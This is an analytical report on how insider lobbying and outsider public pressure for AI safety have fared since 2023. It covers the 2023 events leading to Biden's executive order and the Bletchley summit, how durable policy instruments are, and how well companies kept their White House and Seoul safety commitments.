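# What insider and outsider strategies for AI safety have achieved since 2023

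## The two strategies and how to judge their results

AI safety, as a political cause, is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from doing severe harm, whether by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping human control. It grew out of a small research field that had little to do with politics. In 2023, after ChatGPT had become familiar to the public, governments started asking what to do about AI, and people who had worried about these risks for years had a chance to change policy. Some pursued an insider strategy, which relies on access. They advised officials, drafted text, placed staff in government and negotiated with companies. Others pursued an outsider strategy, applying pressure through open letters, the press, street protest, mass contact with legislators and, later, elections. Advocates have argued ever since about which strategy works.

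### Access and pressure

The terms "insider" and "outsider" come from British political science. Wyn Grant developed the distinction in 1978 to classify interest groups, according to *Policy Networks and the Distinction Between Insider and Outsider Groups* by Marsh, Toke and colleagues. In *Interest Groups and Public Policy* (1994), Maloney, Jordan and McLaughlin pointed out that people using the distinction confused a group's strategy (what it does) with its status (whether officials see it as a group to consult). In *Pressure Politics* (2004), Grant accepted that changes in British politics had opened the distinction to new criticisms, but thought it still had some use.

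Defining the two strategies by who uses them works poorly for AI, where well-connected people often choose pressure and protesters sometimes get meetings. A clearer definition classifies each act by whether it uses access or pressure, regardless of who is acting. A professor with friends in the ministry who signs an open letter is using pressure, while a protest organiser who meets a minister's adviser is using access.

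Election money shows why. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI. It can probably get a meeting with most officials it wants to see. It also gave $40 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit behind a network that backed candidates in the 2026 midterms, according to Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*. Sorted by who paid, that is insider money. Sorted by route it is pressure, since an advert works on a legislator's fear of losing and needs no conversation. (The political scientist Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, goes further and treats the selection of decision-makers as a channel of its own, separate both from lobbying officials and from campaigning for public opinion.)

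In *The invisible side of AI governance*, Charbel draws on experience as co-founder of CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, to sort meetings with officials into three kinds. In a "bazooka" meeting, the visitor delivers urgent talking points regardless of what the official needs. A "useful assistant" finds out what the official is working on this month, sends a short note about it and makes introductions. The assistant becomes an advisor when, weeks or months later, the official calls with a question closer to the visitor's real concern. Charbel thinks the bazooka is tolerable in a parliament with hundreds of members, but that one bad meeting can ruin the relationship in the executive, where three or four connected people may decide everything. Charbel admits that the patient approach is also risky, because a visitor who never raises the alarming part has become a sycophant.

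Outsiders make a different bet. They say what they believe, extinction included, and count on publicity reaching policymakers through the media that policymakers read.

A lot of work falls between the two strategies. Charbel describes a spectrum and notes that several distinctions tend to go together but are not the same: hidden or visible, executive or legislative, and practical or intellectual. ControlAI, a campaign group, briefs British members of parliament one by one. This gives it access, but the access is fairly visible and is to legislators, and the group also campaigns publicly.

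### Who worked each route in 2023

The table covers the better-known organisations and where their money came from. It leaves out the companies, which had lobbyists of their own.

| Organisation | Main work in 2023 | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon Institute for Public Service | Access: placed fellows in Congress and federal agencies | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | Access: analysis and advice for US officials | Government contracts, plus Open Philanthropy grants |
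| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | Access: policy research and advice | Open Philanthropy |
| ARC Evals (now METR) | Access: tested models by agreement with their developers | Private philanthropy |
| Center for AI Safety | Pressure: a one-sentence public statement on extinction risk | Open Philanthropy |
| Future of Life Institute | Pressure: an open letter calling for a six-month pause | Largely a 2021 cryptocurrency gift from Vitalik Buterin |
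| PauseAI | Pressure: street protests | Volunteers and individual donors |

Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025, is the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It has funded both routes, but has given far more to access. Its spending has grown, and Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* puts the amount given to groups "navigating transformative AI" at more than $205 million since January 2024. The same article discloses that the foundation is the main funder of Transformer, a publication on AI policy. A think tank, a former official and a reporter who all credit the same meeting may therefore not be three independent sources, though this does not discredit any of their accounts.

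By contrast, Holly Elmore, who later led PauseAI's American branch, was raising money in 2023 for little more than one salary.

### How each instrument comes undone

A win matters more if it is hard to reverse. AI policy instruments can be roughly ranked from easiest to hardest to undo.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company or state that no law enforces and that its maker can drop. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, an early safety framework, in September 2023. A safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic promised in the policy to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. In February 2026 the company dropped the pledge, which it could do without any outsider's agreement. Semafor's *Anthropic eases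 AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports an executive's reasoning that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons, including an anti-regulatory political climate and tests too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a danger line. Anthropic's published version history lists three more revisions by the end of May.

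An executive order is a US president's instruction to federal agencies. Presidents can amend or revoke earlier orders "by simply issuing new ones", as a contributor to the Yale Journal on Regulation puts it. President Trump revoked President Biden's October 2023 order on AI this way. Most executive orders survive, though, and revoking one cannot undo all its results if it has already moved money, property or staff.

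Agencies are more durable, but less so than their reputation suggests. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, followed 426 US agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that about three in five no longer existed by the end of the period. Political turnover was a main cause, because opponents who failed to stop an agency's creation try again once they hold power. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on new technology, lasted from 1972 to 1995. Lewis expected agencies founded by statute to be harder to abolish, since ending them takes legislation and they can build support on the committees that fund them. He also expected larger agencies to last longer, which would put a small AI testing institute at a disadvantage.

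A government can also keep an agency but change its purpose. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. Lewis counts an agency that survives in part as terminated only if it loses its name, location and function together, so a new name alone is not enough. This rule is sensible for the AI institutes too, which should be judged by what their staff still do and with what budget.

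A statute gives way only to another statute or to a court. Even so, this can happen fast. Colorado passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024, and legislators later postponed its start to June 30, 2026. McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026) sets out what followed:

- On April 9 the AI company xAI sued, and on April 24 the US Justice Department joined in on its side.
- On April 27 a federal magistrate judge approved an order, which xAI and the state's attorney general had both sought, that put enforcement on hold.
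- On May 1 legislators introduced a replacement built around notices to consumers, without the duty to prevent discrimination.
- On May 14 the governor signed it, with a start date of January 1, 2027.

So the original law never took effect. Its sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, also sponsored the replacement, and told CBS News (2026) of the first attempt, "I was maybe a little bit ahead of my time". State laws also risk preemption, because Congress can override them with a federal law on the same matter.

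The instruments are ranked by how hard each is to undo, not by how much its content matters. Ideas can move from weaker instruments into ones that are harder to undo. GovAI counts company frameworks among the foundations of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic claims some credit for its own framework. But while the duty to write and publish a framework moved into law, the promise to pause stayed in company policy, where the company that made it could delete it.

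### Four tests

Advocates' lists of achievements tend to mix announcements, laws and things that were coming anyway. Four questions separate them.

1. Did the result arrive? A government that announces an institute has delivered once the institute has staff and tests models. This test is harsh on defensive work. As Dür notes, a group that fails to get what it wants may still have stopped something worse, and blocking a bad bill leaves nothing to point at.

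2. Would it have happened anyway? The answer depends on the counterfactual, meaning what the world would have looked like without the action. Governments often do what a group wants for reasons of their own. Dür calls one version structural power: business can get its way simply because officials want its investment. The proper baseline is therefore the success rate of groups that did nothing. *Structural lobbying power?* (2026) takes this up with a survey of interest-group leaders in eight European polities, including leaders of organisations that hardly lobbied at all. AI policy has no such baseline.

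3. Did it bind anyone? A rule binds if someone who would rather ignore it faces a penalty for doing so. Anthropic's pause pledge bound only Anthropic, and only for as long as Anthropic chose. Colorado's 2024 law would have bound a great many companies and ended up binding none.

4. Did it outlast a change of government? The main trial came in January 2025, when Trump succeeded Biden. Britain had a milder one in July 2024, when Labour replaced the Conservatives. Charbel concedes that this is where access is weakest, since it depends on who sits in the cabinet that year and mostly evaporates on election day.

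In a 2011 Stanford Social Innovation Review article on advocacy in general, Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt made a similar case for the fourth test. They wanted funders to judge campaigns over the longest feasible period, because some reforms, such as airline deregulation, set off changes that protect them, while others, such as the US Tax Reform Act of 1986, are gradually undone. A few years is a short period by that standard. A result that lasted from 2023 to December 2026 has survived one serious challenge but could still be undone.

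### What counts as evidence of cause

Three of the tests concern facts that anyone can look up. People disagree about the remaining test, whether the result would have happened anyway, and four kinds of evidence are relevant to it.

The simplest way to judge whether a strategy worked is to look at the order of events. If a letter comes out in March and a government acts in May, the letter might have caused the action. Timing can rule out a cause, but it is weak evidence for one, particularly in a year like 2023, when letters, product launches, hearings and private briefings all came at once. Teles and Schmitt illustrate the problem in the Stanford Social Innovation Review by comparing the American campaigns for health care reform and for limits on carbon emissions. Both spent heavily for many years and used many of the same methods. Health reform became law in 2010, but the carbon bill never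 reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt acknowledge that the difference may have been mostly luck.

Testimony from the officials who made the decision is better, when it is available, because they know which memo they read. But they also have reasons to distort their accounts. Dür describes a pattern in which lobbyists claim impact while officials insist that nobody swayed them. Lobbyists sometimes understate their influence too, to avoid provoking opponents into organising. People also tend to remember events as neater than they were.

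A third kind of evidence is matching text. If a phrase from an advocate's proposal appears in the official document, and no one else had proposed it, that is fairly strong evidence of the advocate's influence. Charbel's claim that CeSIA helped add questions on whistleblower protection and risk thresholds to the Hiroshima AI Process, a scheme started by the G7 under which AI companies report on their safety practices, can be checked this way. But Charbel quotes an objection from Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI that officials adopt language they already found acceptable, so a borrowed sentence may show that the advocate had adapted to the government. Matching text also favours small, precise requests over campaigns that change what ministers are willing to discuss at all, because those would leave no wording to match.

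Another test is to compare these countries with ones where nobody lobbied or protested. If those countries adopted the same policy at the same time, advocacy probably did not cause it. Clean comparisons are rare, though, because governments copy each other and the same product launches and scares reach all of them. Advocates also tend to set up where they expect a hearing, so the comparison can credit them with responsiveness that already existed. Pressure in one country can also affect others. Charbel grants that English-language press coverage of AI risk created many of the opportunities that insiders in continental Europe later used.

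All four kinds of evidence are biased in ways that depend on whether a group uses an insider or an outsider strategy. Charbel estimates that about 70 per cent of CeSIA's work consists of private memos and letters to a single policymaker. Dür warns that lobbying behind closed doors leaves a gap in the causal chain, which researchers may take as proof that nothing happened. Case studies also tend to cover conflicts that draw public attention. So anyone relying on the public record will probably give insiders too little credit and outsiders too much, for example by crediting a march with whatever came after it.

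The concealment also shields insiders from being wrong in public, whereas a protest that achieves nothing fails visibly. A commenter on Charbel's essay, who works in the same French circles, doubted that CeSIA had caused the outcomes for which it claimed partial credit. Charbel edited the essay to say that CeSIA had not been in the vast majority of the rooms it described. The commenter replied that the edit settled most of the worry about credit, but that invisible work has "no correction loop" because nobody criticises it or sees it fail.

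Dür recommends combining methods because their weaknesses differ. An insider's claim deserves most weight when both distinctive text and an official with no reason to give undue credit support it. Outsiders' effects seldom show up in wording, so the best evidence for them is an official's statement that public attention changed what was possible. This evidence is stronger if private advocates in that country had long sought the same thing without success.

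## What moved governments in 2023: public alarm or quiet lobbying

When OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, the dangers of advanced AI were a minor subject in Washington and London. Eleven months later President Biden signed an executive order on AI, and two days after that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak opened an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. People who favour public pressure credit the open letters and the fear they spread, while those who favour insider access credit advisers and think tanks that had worked on the subject for years. A third view is that neither mattered much, because the chatbots were startling enough by themselves to move governments and the companies making them were asking for rules.

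### From ChatGPT to Bletchley Park

- November 30, 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT.
- March 14, 2023: OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model.
- March 22: The Future of Life Institute published its pause letter. The signatories, who included Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the laboratories refused, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium.
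- Late March: Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, demonstrated ChatGPT to him in the Oval Office.
- April 17: Twelve members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act, a general law on AI then under negotiation, answered the pause letter with an open letter of their own.
- May 1: Geoffrey Hinton, another AI pioneer, announced that he had left Google and could now speak freely about the risks.
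- May 4: Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House.
- May 16: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate subcommittee.
- May 24: Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.
- May 30: The Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement, which begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war.
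- June 7: Sunak announced that Britain would host a summit.
- July 21: Seven companies made voluntary commitments at the White House.
- October 26: Sunak announced the UK institute.
- October 30: Biden signed the executive order.
- November 1 and 2: Governments and companies met at Bletchley Park.

Many of these events are too close together for their order to show much about what moved governments. For example, in an interview with Steven Levy, reproduced by Ben's Bites, Prabhakar remembered picking a topic for the demonstration because Biden had just given Bruce Springsteen a National Medal of Arts. That ceremony took place on March 21, and the pause letter is dated March 22, so Biden could have seen the chatbot before or after he heard of the letter.

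### The case for public alarm

Some officials cited the letters directly. Twelve European legislators, including the two who led the Parliament's work on the AI Act, thought parts of the pause letter alarmist but agreed that the subject needed urgent political attention. They promised rules for powerful general-purpose systems and asked Biden and the president of the European Commission to call a summit. In his speech of October 26 (UK government, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023), Sunak quoted the extinction statement, though he added that nobody should lose sleep over the risk. He also promised that the new institute would examine everything from bias to "the most extreme risks of all".

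The public was also growing uneasy. Pew Research Center asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in August 2023.

Support for the letters' demands depended on how pollsters worded the question. When YouGov asked about a six-month pause in April 2023, between 58 and 61 per cent supported it, depending on the framing. Rethink Priorities, a research group, used more neutral wording and found 51 per cent in favour and 25 per cent against. It also asked Americans about the extinction statement a few days after its release, and 59 per cent agreed while 26 per cent disagreed. But when it asked how much they worried in daily life about AI's effects, about 72 per cent answered "little" or "not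 at all". Anton Leicht, a policy writer, argues in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* that safety rules poll well but AI safety hardly appears when voters rank their priorities, so politicians lose little by ignoring it.

Some of the polling was itself advocacy. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) reports that Rethink Priorities had received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy the year before to study AI governance. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a group that wanted to slow the development of superintelligence, launched in August, and within about two months its polls and research had appeared in Axios, Vox and other outlets. It had also met two dozen lawmakers, so the polls probably served as briefing material too.

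Press attention helped to put AI on the Senate's agenda. Senator Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said at the May 16 hearing that it could not have happened a year earlier, because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness". That day's Associated Press story, carried by Fortune (2023), traced the White House meeting to the same public concern. The worries it listed were cheating on homework, false information, copyright and jobs, but not extinction.

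The extinction message had little effect even at the hearing itself. *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, shows that Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, quoted Altman's old remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs", which was Blumenthal's own nightmare. Altman answered about jobs, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside him, pointed out that Altman had never named his worst fear. No government imposed a moratorium, and when the pause came up later in the hearing, Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months.

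The best evidence for this explanation comes from Britain, where Sunak announced the summit eight days after the extinction statement came out. But six days before the extinction statement, Sunak and the three company heads had already listed "existential threats" among the risks they discussed, in a joint statement included in the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). All three heads then signed the extinction statement. The private meeting and the public appeal involved some of the same people in the same week, so it is hard to credit one and not the other.

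### The case for quiet lobbying

People worried about AI had been placing experts in Washington since well before ChatGPT. Jason Matheny was the founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank. He then led White House policy on technology and national security, and became president of RAND in July 2022 (U.S. Congress, *Jason Matheny Biography*, 2023). While at the White House he brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 law that lets universities and nonprofits lend staff to the government. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the government reimbursed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), which draws on released records. Open Philanthropy had given CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021.

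Buchanan helped design the limits on exports of advanced chips to China, which the administration announced in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT was released. This is a fairly clear example of well-placed advisers shaping AI policy without public alarm, although many officials wanted to hold back China for reasons unrelated to AI safety.

The best-known evidence is two Politico reports from late 2023. The first, in October, concerned congressional and agency fellows whose salaries Open Philanthropy funded through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised its findings. More than a dozen fellows worked in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators helping Majority Leader Chuck Schumer lead the Senate's inquiry into AI each had a fellow working on AI or a related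 subject. So did Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Others worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and on the House Science and Senate Commerce committees.

Politico's second report, in December, was about RAND's role in the executive order. Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, repeated its findings in a letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, mainly for Section 4, which required developers of the most powerful models to report on their training and safety tests. Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help days before the signing. Cruz added that Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND official, had made six recommendations to a Senate subcommittee on September 19, and that the order contained all six.

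This is better evidence than most insider claims have, because it combines a text with an admission. It still needs some discounting, because Cruz wanted RAND's part to look large, while RAND's spokesperson, who described initial recommendations for some provisions, wanted it to look small. The match with the six recommendations is also weaker evidence than it seems. Alstott testified less than six weeks before the signing, when the White House had been at work for months, so he may have been describing ideas already in the draft. But both sides agree that RAND supplied recommendations for the order.

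The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT's release. The draft sorted AI systems by their use and barely covered general-purpose models, which have many uses. The Future of Life Institute, later known for the pause letter, was already lobbying EU lawmakers in 2021 to close that gap. The member states negotiated a common position covering general-purpose AI before ChatGPT's release and adopted it six days after, on December 6, 2022. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* also credits safety advocates working within regulatory bodies with the Act's requirements on transparency and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

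For Britain, Leicht traces both the UK institute and the summit to Sunak's repeated meetings with prominent safety advocates. Leicht plausibly argues that these meetings worked because politicians in 2023 knew they did not understand AI and readily admitted it. Few experts could explain it to them, and those who did could add their own warnings. Biden also admitted how little he knew, telling a meeting on AI in San Francisco that June "I have a lot to learn", according to the transcript kept by The American Presidency Project.

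Even so, the most prominent British insider entered government after making his case in public. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, published an essay in the Financial Times in April 2023 arguing for a slower race to what he called "God-like AI". In June the government made him chair of its Foundation Model Taskforce, which had £100 million in initial funding and later became the UK AI Safety Institute.

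Some of the lobbying also started too late to have shaped governments' response. Matsakis found several policy groups that were only months old in October 2023, most of them linked to effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that also produced Open Philanthropy. One had begun publishing in late September, and the Center for AI Safety had only recently registered its first federal lobbyist. These groups arrived because politicians were already interested. Only the older network of CSET, RAND, Horizon and the advocates in Brussels was in place early enough.

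### Whether the fellowships amounted to capture

Many of Politico's sources thought the fellowships were a conflict of interest. They mainly complained that the fellows steered Congress towards distant risks and away from rules that would restrict technology companies immediately. According to The New American, a conservative magazine, the Berkeley AI researcher Deborah Raji argued that Open Philanthropy's network favoured licensing for powerful AI, which would entrench the companies closest to the funder because only a few rich firms could cope with it.

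Those ties were real. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, had been a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. Matheny was one of five members of the trust that oversees Anthropic, and he also sat on Horizon's board. According to Cruz, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy describes a $10.5 million gift that Matheny could spend at his discretion. Cruz, from the political right, reached a conclusion close to Raji's, that large AI companies were shaping policy from the inside to hold back competitors. In his letter to RAND, he also accused it of joining a censorship campaign, but his evidence for that was weaker, mostly research on misinformation and government contracts to study it.

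Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that the foundation was separate from Horizon and denied having a say in choosing, training or placing fellows. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff", and that President Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, defended its part in the order as ordinary work, saying that RAND researches pressing topics and shares its findings (DailyAI, *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order*, 2023).

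These replies answer the suspicion that funders gave orders, and nobody has produced evidence that they did. The remaining criticism is that a foundation can change which worries come up in meetings, without instructing anyone, by paying for a dozen people who share its priorities. The Washington Examiner, which is critical of the network, concedes that donors often back people who already agree with them, but adds that by some accounts this still gives rich donors' preferences more weight. That seems right, and it applies to other money too. Lazzaro notes that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022.

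The charge that the fellows served the leading AI companies has held up less well. Neither Congress nor Biden's order created a licensing regime, and the order's reporting duties fell on the largest developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Altman had also asked for licensing publicly, at a televised Senate hearing.

### The case for the products and their makers

Legislators could try AI at their desks, which is seldom possible with a dangerous technology. Blumenthal opened the May hearing by playing a statement written by ChatGPT and spoken in a clone of his voice, made by software trained on his floor speeches. Senator Marsha Blackburn had asked ChatGPT for a song in the style of the country singer Garth Brooks. Senator Mazie Hirono's staff had used AI to write a speech in her style on the Supreme Court's abortion ruling, and it was good enough that she joked about whether she still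 needed the staff.

Biden's aides tell a similar story about him. At Prabhakar's demonstration, ChatGPT explained an old lawsuit between New Jersey and Delaware to an imaginary first grader, then drafted a legal brief about it and a song in Springsteen's style. An image generator put Biden's dog behind the Oval Office desk. Prabhakar told Levy that Biden already knew of AI, and that the main thing that changed in that period was "his sense of urgency". Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had seen fake pictures of himself and learned that three seconds of someone's voice were enough to fake a conversation (Boak and O'Brien, 2023, *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry*).

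Reed also said that Biden had watched the latest *Mission: Impossible* film at Camp David, in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine, and had found "plenty more to worry about". The anecdote spread widely, but the film cannot have prompted Biden's concern or the order. When it opened on July 12, Biden was already alarmed and the order was months in the making, as Fortune (2023) pointed out.

Regret over social media made all of these people quicker to react, without AI campaigners having to make the comparison for them. Blumenthal told the hearing that Congress had "failed to meet the moment on social media", Senator Dick Durbin said he did not want to repeat the mistake, and Boak and O'Brien report that Biden thought the same.

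Companies themselves also asked for regulation. Durbin could not recall large corporations ever coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". Altman proposed a new agency to license the most capable models, safety standards that included tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape, and independent audits. Asked which models the rules should cover, he said the easiest line to draw was a compute threshold, which would cover only models trained with more than a set amount of computation. He would have preferred to define the line by dangerous abilities, such as helping to create new biological agents. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, instead asked for rules on particular uses of AI and none on the technology itself.

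These requests came late to be a cause of government action, though. Altman testified almost two months after Biden's demonstration and twelve days after the White House meeting. Blumenthal thanked Altman and Montgomery for meeting senators privately as well as in public, so the seemingly spontaneous requests for rules were partly the companies' own quiet lobbying. At the same hearing, Marcus said the big companies' preferred plan came down to "Trust us".

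Other countries offer a better test of whether the chatbots alone were enough to make governments act. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on privacy grounds at the end of March 2023, using existing law. China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI in April, without a comparable domestic campaign of open letters or privately funded fellows. The Chinese rules differed greatly from the American and British approaches. Matsakis describes an October draft that required companies to sample 4,000 pieces of content from each training database and blacklist any database with more than 5 per cent "illegal and negative information". Governments that had heard from different people, or from nobody, wrote very different rules in response to the same chatbots.

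### That governments acted, and what they wrote

The AI products are the most likely explanation for why governments acted in 2023 at all. They fit the timing in every country, and the people closest to Biden's decision give this explanation. Officials tend to deny that lobbyists swayed them, so it proves little that neither Reed nor Prabhakar mentioned RAND. Still, without the letters or the fellows, Washington would probably have issued some order on AI within a year or so, and it would have dealt mostly with fraud, privacy, discrimination and jobs.

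The text of the order owes more to access, of several kinds. Reed's account suggests that the provisions on labelling AI-generated content came from Biden's own reaction to fakes. Those on civil rights and workers reflect what Boak and O'Brien describe as significant pressure from labour and civil rights groups. The American Civil Liberties Union was among the groups that met with the White House, and the administration had published principles for an "AI Bill of Rights" in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. This breadth also counts against the fear that the safety network had crowded out concern about present harms.

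AI safety insiders have their strongest claim to influence in Section 4 of the executive order. RAND's involvement is well documented, and neither the polls nor the president's worries about deepfakes would have led anyone to write reporting rules for large training runs. It is less clear how much RAND itself contributed, since Altman had publicly suggested a compute threshold five months earlier and others had proposed one too. The general-purpose AI provisions in the EU's 2022 text are also good evidence that access worked, though with a longer lead time.

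Public alarm had little visible effect on the wording of American policy. Its effect was clearest in Britain, where Prime Minister Rishi Sunak talked openly about extinction and made AI safety the subject of an international summit. He had discussed existential threats with the heads of AI companies before the extinction statement appeared, but after the pause letter and Hinton's departure from Google had made the subject front-page news. A reasonable guess is that advisers and company heads persuaded him, and that the letters made it respectable for him to repeat in public what he had heard in private.

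## Company pledges and whether they were kept

Governments began by obtaining promises from the AI companies. On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to voluntary commitments at the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Such agreements are quick to reach because they need no vote in Congress. Researchers have since checked how much of what they promised the signatories did.

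### The White House commitments

The companies made eight promises, covering safety testing, security and public trust. The July text applied only to models more powerful than any then available, so it did not cover existing models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. For the companies that signed in September, the White House changed the threshold to each company's own most advanced model. The promises would last until regulation on the same subjects came into force, and nobody set up a way to monitor them.

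In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the text of the commitments into 30 items, each of which a company either satisfied or did not. They looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and item and agreed on 363, about three-quarters. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

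The average company satisfied 53 per cent of the items. Apple came last with 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Anthropic scored 80 per cent, and OpenAI came top with 25 items out of 30:

| Promise | OpenAI's score | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Test models for dangerous abilities, using inside and outside testers | 3 of 3 | |
| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 4 of 4 | |
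| Protect the weights of unreleased models | 2 of 3 | A programme to detect insider threats |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 of 2 | |
| Help people recognise AI-made audio and images | 4 of 4 | |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and safety | 5 of 7 | Limitations; appropriate uses |
| Do research on risks to society | 3 of 4 | Empowering trust and safety teams |
| Apply AI to major social problems and educate the public | 2 of 3 | Helping citizens understand AI |

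Few companies did better on the items OpenAI missed. Only Google and Inflection got the point for trust and safety, which required a company to name its trust and safety team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act. No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with government, because they had signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

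Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the average was 17 per cent. (The body of the paper also gives 22.9 per cent, but that is impossible if eleven companies scored zero and none scored above two-thirds.)

A zero in this study means the researchers found no published evidence, but only one of the eight promises was about publishing anything. A company with excellent security might sensibly keep quiet about it and score zero. Other scores are too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks on labelling AI-made audio and images, many because they make no models that produce either. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child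 exploitation.

It is also unclear whether the promises changed anything. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which it would have done anyway to sell them. The seven original signatories scored 69 per cent on average, compared with 45 per cent for the September group. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the White House commitments largely described what the leading companies were already doing.

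### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies made promises that are easier to check, which the UK government published as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later, among them firms from China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Each agreed to name thresholds beyond which a model's severe risks would be intolerable, and to publish a safety framework explaining how it would stay below them. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if no mitigation could keep the risk below a threshold. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

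By December 2025 twelve companies had published a frontier safety framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). More than half of the frameworks date from 2025 (*International AI Safety Report 2025*, 2025), so most companies published close to the deadline or after it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that six signatories had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Two large Chinese developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had neither signed nor published.

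Many of the published frameworks left out part of the central promise made in Seoul. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve and conditions for halting development in eight. By the end of 2025, only six companies, fewer than a third of the signatories, had published both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft.

Companies did not always follow the frameworks they published. xAI had committed in its framework to share its evaluation results, but in July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which a developer normally reports a model's tests and limitations.

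### How much the frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, graded the text of the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Each framework received between 0 and 100 per cent on each criterion, with "we may consider" scoring lower than "we will". The median framework scored 18 per cent overall, and Cohere's scored lowest at 8 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

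Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, one point ahead of OpenAI. Its score is the average of four equally weighted parts:

- **Identifying risks, 26 per cent.** Anthropic was one of only three companies to score above 10 per cent for explaining why it left some risks out. Like everyone else, it had no process for discovering kinds of risk that nobody had listed yet.
- **Analysing risks, 21 per cent.** It got 50 per cent for describing its danger thresholds in words. It got less than 10 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept. Its commitment to stop earned 50 per cent, the joint highest mark, because it was firm about pausing training and vaguer about models already in use.
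- **Reducing risks, 41 per cent.** It got 100 per cent for saying how often it would test models, and 40 per cent each for security and for safeguards against misuse, where it described its existing measures in detail and the next level only in outline. It got nothing for letting outside evaluators publish without interference, and neither did anyone else.
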